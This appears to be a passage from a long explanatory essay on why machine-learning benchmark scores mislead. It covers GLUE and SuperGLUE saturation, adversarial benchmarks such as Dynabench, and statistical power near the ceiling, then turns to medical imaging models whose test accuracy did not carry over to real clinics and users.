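Later models largely caught up with people. SuperGLUE includes a version of the diagnostic set with two labels instead of three. On a scale of 100, the best BERT-based model scored 38.0 on this version in 2019, and people scored 77.0. Google's PaLM scored 72.9, according to a table of leading systems that Declerck and colleagues published in 2023. The first reading therefore became more accurate over time, but much of the improvement came after models had passed the human average on GLUE, when GLUE scores could hardly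 reflect it.

Rank on a saturated leaderboard was also a poor guide to how a model would do without task-specific training. Declerck and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 in which ChatGPT, given no training examples from the tasks, scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing would give 50. The best fine-tuned system scored 99.4. ChatGPT's score may partly reflect the wording of the request, and it is weak evidence about later versions. Still, few people would have guessed from these scores that ChatGPT could hold a conversation and the fine-tuned system could not.

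### Why speed weakened confidence

A test that models pass quickly is not necessarily a bad one. GLUE's creators wrote about *current* methods, and their statement was correct when they made it, because BERT appeared only months later. They may have underestimated how fast the field would move.

However, their forecast also assumed that a high score would require a good deal of understanding. Since high scores came so soon, either models had learned to understand English much faster than specialists thought possible, or the tasks required less understanding than specialists had assumed. Results on the HANS test set already supported the second explanation, since BERT had relied on word overlap there despite its high score on MNLI.

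SuperGLUE strengthened the doubt because its creators had learned from GLUE. They tested every candidate task on BERT and on people before accepting it, but the remaining gaps between them closed sooner than the creators expected. Evidently, examining a task or trying one strong model on it did not let specialists judge how much understanding a later model would need to do well.

Models were also passing the human baseline sooner after a benchmark's release. According to AI Index figures, they took 25 months to pass the human F1 score on the first version of SQuAD, from August 2016 to September 2018, though they had passed the stricter exact-match score in January 2018. They took 10 months on the second version, which added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraphs do not answer. Handwriting and speech benchmarks from earlier decades had remained useful for many years. A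 benchmark that lasts less than a year leaves researchers little time to find out what it measures before people start quoting its scores.

### How common the pattern was

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They traced how the record score on each benchmark changed, keeping only records with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks use several metrics. A program then sorted the curves by shape:

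| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth. About a third of the curves flattened early, but their shape does not show why. The paper names three possible causes: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the ceiling. The procedure cannot distinguish these causes because it rescaled every curve to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. A benchmark on which progress stopped at 60% therefore looks the same as one on which it stopped at 99%. Ott and colleagues also estimate that the website held only about a third of record-setting results, so some curves may be flat because entries are missing.

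The 35% thus refers to benchmarks on which scores stopped rising, only some of which were saturated in GLUE's sense. Many other benchmarks attracted too little attention for anyone to tell whether they were saturated, and almost half of the 3,765 had results from fewer than three points in time.

Ott and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from several different tasks, which should take longer to saturate, and reporting a separate score for each task instead of one overall score. GLUE's history supports the second recommendation better than the first. GLUE had nine tasks and SuperGLUE had eight, yet both saturated quickly, probably because better pretraining raised scores on nearly all the tasks at once. Separate scores would have made it obvious how much the comparison with human performance depended on WNLI.

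### Dynabench

Facebook researchers and colleagues at several universities proposed a more radical remedy. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a website on which people write test examples while a current model tries to answer them. For natural language inference it works as follows:

1. The website shows the writer a passage and a label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model is likely to get wrong.
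3. If the model gives the wrong answer, other people check that the writer's label is correct.
4. Researchers use the examples to test and train stronger models, and start a new round with one or more of these as the opponent.

The method produces hard tests. Models that scored above 90% on the older datasets SNLI and MNLI scored no more than 50% in the second and third rounds. Over four rounds, writers produced 170,294 inference examples, about 33% of which caused confirmed model errors. The rate was 35% for sentiment analysis, which some researchers regarded as solved because the best systems scored above 95% on GLUE's version of the task. Kiela and colleagues conclude that language processing is far from solved.

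These rates measure how often people succeed when they are trying to fool a model, so they are much higher than its error rate in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues chose this measure because they consider worst-case performance more important than average performance for systems used in critical settings. An inference example costs about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but they think the extra cost could be worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer.

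Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, and George Dahl of Google rejected this approach in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They agreed that existing benchmarks were broken but argued that selecting examples on which current models fail "ultimately only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". Such selection can remove whole areas of language that those models already handle well, so a later model could lose those skills without losing any points.

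It can also reward a model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of ordinary examples, and researchers build a test from the ones it gets wrong. Model B is also wrong on 10% of ordinary examples, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it scores 90% on the new test. Model C is wrong on only 5% of ordinary examples, but A gets all of these wrong too, so C scores 50%, far below B, even though it makes half as many mistakes on ordinary examples.

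Kiela and colleagues anticipated part of this. They suggest using several models with different designs as opponents, testing new models on every round as well as on ordinary data, and mixing adversarial examples with natural ones. With several opponents, an example no longer depends on the quirks of one model, which weakens the objection about A, B and C. However, using several opponents still leaves out the examples that all of them get right. Declerck and colleagues add that writers may overemphasize rare events or concentrate on a few weaknesses they have found.

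The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional contests that compare how hard several models are to fool, as long as researchers use an ordinary benchmark for routine testing. Adversarial examples are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often those faults will matter, which still requires a benchmark with examples that were not chosen because a model failed on them.

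### Four criteria, applied to GLUE

Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria for an ordinary benchmark and believe that no existing benchmark for hard, general language tasks meets them all.

Bowman and Dahl begin with validity, meaning that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The examples therefore have to cover the full range of language used in that setting, without artifacts that let a model get near-human scores without the skill being tested. GLUE fails on both counts, because its tasks cover only single sentences and pairs of sentences, and many MNLI labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. There is no easy remedy. For inference, there is no natural supply of sentence pairs to sample from. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they study, while crowdworkers write repetitive, easy examples. Bowman and Dahl favor combining approaches,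 such as having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data or paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words.

The labels also have to be reliable. Careless mistakes and vague instructions are relatively easy to fix, but sometimes competent people disagree about the right label. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some people, including officials, have said yes. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give, so it may outscore every individual person without understanding the sentence better. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples from several entailment datasets. GLUE's task of matching Quora questions probably had this problem. Benchmark builders can discard ambiguous examples or ask models to predict how opinions divide.

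A further criterion is that a benchmark should expose harmful social biases and not reward them. GLUE did not measure bias. SuperGLUE added Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both. Teams had to submit answers to it, but most papers left the result out. The score is also easy to misread, because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score. Vega v2, the first system in Declerck and colleagues' table, has 100.0 on Winogender and −0.4 on the diagnostic set, the same scores as SuperGLUE's simplest word-averaging baseline. Vega v2's perfect score is therefore more likely to come from constant answers than from fairness. Bowman and Dahl admit that no list of biases will satisfy everyone and suggest separate bias tests that maintainers can update.

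### Too few examples near the ceiling

The remaining criterion is statistical power: a benchmark needs enough examples, or hard enough ones, to detect any difference that matters. Consider the most favorable case for a new model, in which it corrects some of an older model's mistakes and makes no new ones. If the two models were really equally good, each example on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either of them. The probability that all k such examples favor the same model is

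2 · (1/2)ᵏ

If a new model corrects some of an older model's mistakes and makes no new ones, a two-sided sign test gives the probability of a result at least this one-sided if the models were equally good. This probability is 6.3% for five corrected examples and 3.1% for six. By the usual 5% standard, the new model has to correct at least six mistakes before anyone can conclude that it is better. On a test with n examples, that is an accuracy gain of 6/n.

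| SuperGLUE task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain | Best score in 2023 | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 146 | 4.1 points | 98.6% | 2 |
| COPA | 500 | 1.2 points | 99.4% | 3 |
| WiC | 1,400 | 0.4 points | 77.7% | about 312 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 0.2 points | 96.0% | 120 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 0.2 points | 92.4% | about 247 |

On WSC and COPA, even a perfect score would not be enough evidence that a model was better than the leader, which made only two or three mistakes. GLUE's WNLI has 146 examples, like WSC, and the same limit of 4.1 points. Many mistakes remain on WiC, but people were right only 80% of the time, so it is unclear how many are model errors and how many reflect doubtful labels.

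Real models also make new mistakes, so their gains must be larger than these to be detected. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of the errors, but they estimate that detecting the first takes a few thousand test examples and detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. The number needed is roughly proportional to d/g², where g is the gain and d is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. If d stays the same, a gain one tenth the size multiplies the number by 100, but if d is also a tenth as large for the stronger models, the factor is nearer 10.

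A benchmark of easy examples has to be very large to remain useful. Bowman and Dahl calculate that collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 inference examples would cost more than $1 million if annotators were paid $15 an hour. They compare this with OpenAI's GPT-3, which was estimated to cost more than $10 million, and argue that the field should weigh the price of better tests against the time and computing power that researchers waste when they cannot measure progress.

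### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

As of October 2026, some newer benchmarks had saturated about as fast as GLUE. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Scores on the standard setup of its maintainer,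 the ARC Prize Foundation, rose from 0.50% at its release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also reported 99.9% with a setup that uses features designed by OpenAI, but did not claim that the model had general intelligence.

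## Relying on a model because of its score

Anyone who acts on a model's answers risks acting on wrong ones. The decision inference, the step from a model's ability at a task to its use for a purpose, therefore needs evidence about the errors the model will make in that person's setting. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups collected such evidence on medical models that had done well in tests, and much of it was discouraging.

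### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model if they believe it will do a particular thing and they stand to lose something if it doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues call that thing a contract. "Classify this X-ray correctly" and "do not discriminate by race" are separate contracts. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust.

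An experimenter can check for this cause by measuring how much people trust a model, changing how well the model fulfills the contract, and measuring their trust again. If their trust stays the same, it was unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of users who trust a model because its interface looks professional. These users may never be disappointed, because a company that can afford a good interface can often afford a good model too. But their trust is still unwarranted, because they would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as much.

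Trust based on a benchmark can fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital buys a model because it leads a chest X-ray leaderboard. If someone made the model worse for the hospital's patients without changing its answers on the benchmark, the hospital would trust it as much as before. Jacovi and colleagues write that trust based on a model's behavior is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. Such trust requires test data that represent the cases the user will meet, conditions that don't change much over time, and a metric that reflects the contract.

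First place on a leaderboard provides none of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would be laid off. Someone could be sure that a model had won and still have no reason to use it. It was also uncertain which model was best, since the top model for grades changed in more than half of the simulated test sets researchers drew from the data.

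A low score doesn't always rule out trust. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random, while the other is more accurate for some groups of people than for others and comes with an explanation of which groups those are. Users can therefore tell when to rely on the second model, but not the first.

### The reliabilist argument

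Few users can follow how a deep network reaches an answer, so they rely mostly on its record. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of reliance for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

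Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. In his version, the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. In theirs, a scientist who thinks that some check establishes a simulation's reliability has to give reasons for trusting the check. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification, which tests whether the program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
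- robustness analysis, which asks whether quite different models agree on a result;
- a history of successful and failed uses of the techniques;
- the judgment of experts, which they consider weak on its own.

They think much of the argument extends to other uses of computers if suitable checks exist. For deep learning, a benchmark is a form of validation. Verification has no close counterpart, because a network that recognizes pneumonia does not implement equations describing what pneumonia looks like. Robustness analysis is also weaker, since networks trained on the same data can give the same answer by relying on the same learned shortcut.

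The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks people should never rely on what they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a record always comes from some population of cases. The espresso machine's record supports a prediction about the next cup made with the same beans and water. Critics of reliabilism call a version of this the generality problem: a network that is reliable for "X-rays from this hospital" may be unreliable for "X-rays", and the theory doesn't specify which description counts. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that moving a historically successful method to a completely different domain can introduce unreliability. They also quote a definition of validation that includes extending a model to the conditions of its intended use and checking that it is accurate enough there, which benchmark testing usually doesn't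 do.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how much a model's performance depends on the patient population. They reproduced CheXNet, a well-known network for chest X-rays, and used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

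Their metric was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
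| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both hospitals looks excellent on the combined test set, although it did no better at either hospital than the version trained there alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of all X-rays with pneumonia in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and guesses within each hospital, would therefore have an AUC of

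0.91 · 0.80 + ½ · (0.91 · 0.20 + 0.09 · 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The first term counts the pairs in which the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. The second counts the pairs from the same hospital, where the rule is right half the time. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test data for this rule, which doesn't use the X-ray images.

A network can easily learn the rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. They then built some training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals and others in which it was roughly ten times as common at one. The imbalance raised scores on new data from the same two hospitals but not on data from Indiana.

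The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is a misleading measure of the loss at a new hospital, though people often quote it as one. The model's 0.815 in Indiana was slightly better than its results at Mount Sinai and NIH taken separately, so the 0.931 from the combined test had exaggerated its ability. The single-hospital versions show the loss more clearly, since they dropped by between 0.055 and 0.085 when each was tested at the other's hospital. It is hard to conclude much from the Indiana results, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

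A difference in how common a disease is would matter even if the model worked equally well everywhere. If π is the share of patients who have the disease, s the share of sick patients the model flags and c the share of healthy patients it clears, then

share of alarms that are correct = π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · (1 − c))

If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, about 82% of alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, but only about 8% at Indiana's rate of 1.0%. A doctor who had learned to trust the alarms at Mount Sinai would be wrong to trust them as much in Indiana.

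### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 many teams reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that in the data behind several of these reports, all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it came from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering that marks a patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

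DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset in which both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on outside images, although the researchers had expected them to do better because the positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

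They then checked whether the loss had a harmless explanation. Simpler models showed the same loss. It also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it. Finally, they edited parts of the images that have nothing to do with the disease. Swapping the side markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, and moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

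These experiments also show a weakness of testing at a second hospital. Some irrelevant cues, including the patient's position, differed between positive and negative X-rays in the same way in both datasets. A network that relied on these cues would therefore keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This estimate is rough because they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on the shared cues.

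Others have since checked datasets for particular cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish COVID-19 images. A dataset can evidently pass a check for two cues and still contain others, especially after someone combines it with negative images from another source.

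### An accurate system in Thai clinics

Even a model that classifies images correctly may not help the people it is meant for. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's network detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

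Researchers had already tested a Google network on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program, and it missed fewer patients who needed a referral than the human graders did. But that test used only images of good enough quality to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The developers had designed it to reject blurred or dark images instead of making unreliable predictions from them. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time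 retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

If the system rejects a fifth of the images and classifies 90% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer on the spot for only 72% of all images. Rejecting bad images is a sensible precaution, and the accuracy figure is still valid for the images the system accepts. But that figure doesn't measure how often the system can correctly tell patients the same day whether to see a specialist.

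The study did not measure patients' health, so it doesn't show that they were worse off than before. The old system was also slow, and one nurse who screened 1,000 patients by herself did better with the tool. The clinics and Google could also work on the problems, for example by letting nurses judge borderline images. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* calls the work one of the first published studies of its kind, so in 2020 hardly anyone knew how often accurate systems had such problems.

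### Subgroups behind a good average

A model can also fail on some patients in the same hospital while its average score stays high. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem. One of its examples is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the NIH collection of X-rays that both Zech's and DeGrave's teams used. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Most of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" showed patients who already had a drain.

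The network's AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for patients with a drain, but only 0.77 for those without one, who are untreated and so are the patients a detector is meant to find.

The overall figure hid this because it is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of sick patients in each subgroup, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of them the model finds, then

overall detection rate = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + ...

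Suppose a network detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients who have a chest drain and 60% in patients who don't. If 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set have a drain, the network detects 88% of cases overall. In an emergency department where no patient has been treated yet, and so none has a drain, the same network would detect 60%.

In this case the developers could have labeled the drains and reported the two groups separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommend that experts list the medically important subgroups before testing. They also tried looking for patterns among a model's errors and grouping similar images automatically. An expert's list can miss subgroups the expert didn't foresee, and automatic groups may have no medical meaning. Results for small groups are also imprecise.

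### Equal scores and different behavior

Underspecification, like testing on the wrong population, can make a record misleading, as Alexander D'Amour and some 40 colleagues, mostly at Google, pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Developers then can't use the test to choose among these models, and which one they end up with depends on chance.

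D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. People catch the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. Early on, when hardly anyone is immune, the number of infected people grows as

I(t) = I(0) · exp((β − γ) · t)

Data from the first weeks reveal only the difference β − γ. The early curve is the same with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 per day as with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. Yet the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 9% in the first case and about 30% in the second. A planner therefore can't choose between the two by how well they fit the early data.

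D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of distorted image. The researchers found similar differences among copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy when they tested it on images from a type of camera not used for the training data.

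Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen report a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the inference task from GLUE, changing only the random seed. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. They then tested the copies on HANS, the test set of misleading word overlap. Some of its sentence pairs swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

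This is a problem for the reliabilist argument, because a good record belongs to one trained copy. Companies routinely retrain a network with the same code and data, and the new copy may have the same benchmark score but different weaknesses. The hospital's good experience with last year's version is therefore weaker evidence about the new one than it seems.

How much the differences between copies matter depends on the use. If a user's cases all resemble the test data, the copies' scores are equally good guides, and the differences may never matter. D'Amour and colleagues chose their additional tests because they expected trouble there. They advise writing down how a model must behave in its application, then choosing among equally accurate copies by testing for that behavior. The final check needs fresh data because of adaptivity.

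### Tests at another site

Zech's and DeGrave's teams both used external validation, testing a finished model on data from places that supplied no training data. This is the most direct way to find out whether a model's performance carries over to new places, and it requires no theory of how the model works. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a model can pass such a test partly by using cues that the training and test sites share. They therefore want developers to explain what a model responds to in addition to validating it externally, although the maps they used to look for cues are also open to doubt.

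A model's score at one external site also doesn't establish how well it will do at others. The Mount Sinai version of the pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.756 in Indiana and 0.717 at NIH. Scores can also differ between sets of data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022.

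A model can also do better on an external test than in actual use. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately on each test set so that the model would catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in it. A hospital would need many of its own X-rays with known diagnoses to do the same.

### Behavioral tests

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed a different idea from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Programmers test a program by checking that each function gives the right output for particular inputs, without looking at the code. CheckList, the method in the paper, does this for language models. A tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

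- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. A model that judges opinions should label "The food wasn't good" as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a complaint about an airline should not change the label.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should push the answer one way. Adding "I hated the seats" should not make a review more positive.

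CheckList's templates and suggestions from a language model let the tester produce many examples of each kind at once. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon often failed on simple negations. They also found basic errors in models that had outscored people on GLUE's task of matching Quora questions. A team responsible for one of the commercial systems had already tested it extensively, but found new faults when they used CheckList. In another experiment, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

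Like adversarial examples, such tests reveal faults but not how often users will encounter them. A model that passes has also been tested only on the abilities that someone thought to list. A list of the skills needed to read an eye scan would not include coping with a slow internet connection. Once a set of templates is public, developers can train on it, as the results on HANS showed.

### Trials in use

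After the fieldwork in the clinics, Google and its Thai partners published a prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). They decided what to measure and then followed patients as they came in. They used the system at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and analyzed data from 7,651 patients. A panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

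The system found 91.4% of the patients whose sight was threatened, while the regional specialists who checked every image found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the others. Overall accuracy was 94.7% for the system and 93.5% for the specialists, a difference that could be due to chance. This is much better evidence for using the system in Thailand than any benchmark score, because it comes from patients, cameras and clinics there.

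The trial had no comparison group, so its accuracy figures can't show whether fewer people went blind. The system referred 31.5% of patients for further care, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight, and the benefit depends on whether those patients could get an appointment. A specialist looked at every image as a precaution, which a larger program might not do. The researchers excluded patients unless both eyes could be photographed. Trials are also slow. This one took more than a year, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

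In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that regulators in the United States and Europe approved medical AI systems mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require proof that the systems improved patients' outcomes.

### Chatbots and their users

A later experiment compared test performance with use more directly. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

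The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they did worse than people using a Google search. It attributes this to how the volunteers described the problems to the chatbots.

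Bean and colleagues also found that two cheaper tests, standard medical exam questions and conversations in which a language model played the patient, would not have predicted the result. The human participants were healthy people acting out a script and may have tried less hard than someone in pain, and all three chatbots are old by 2026 standards. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only another experiment with people could show whether it does.
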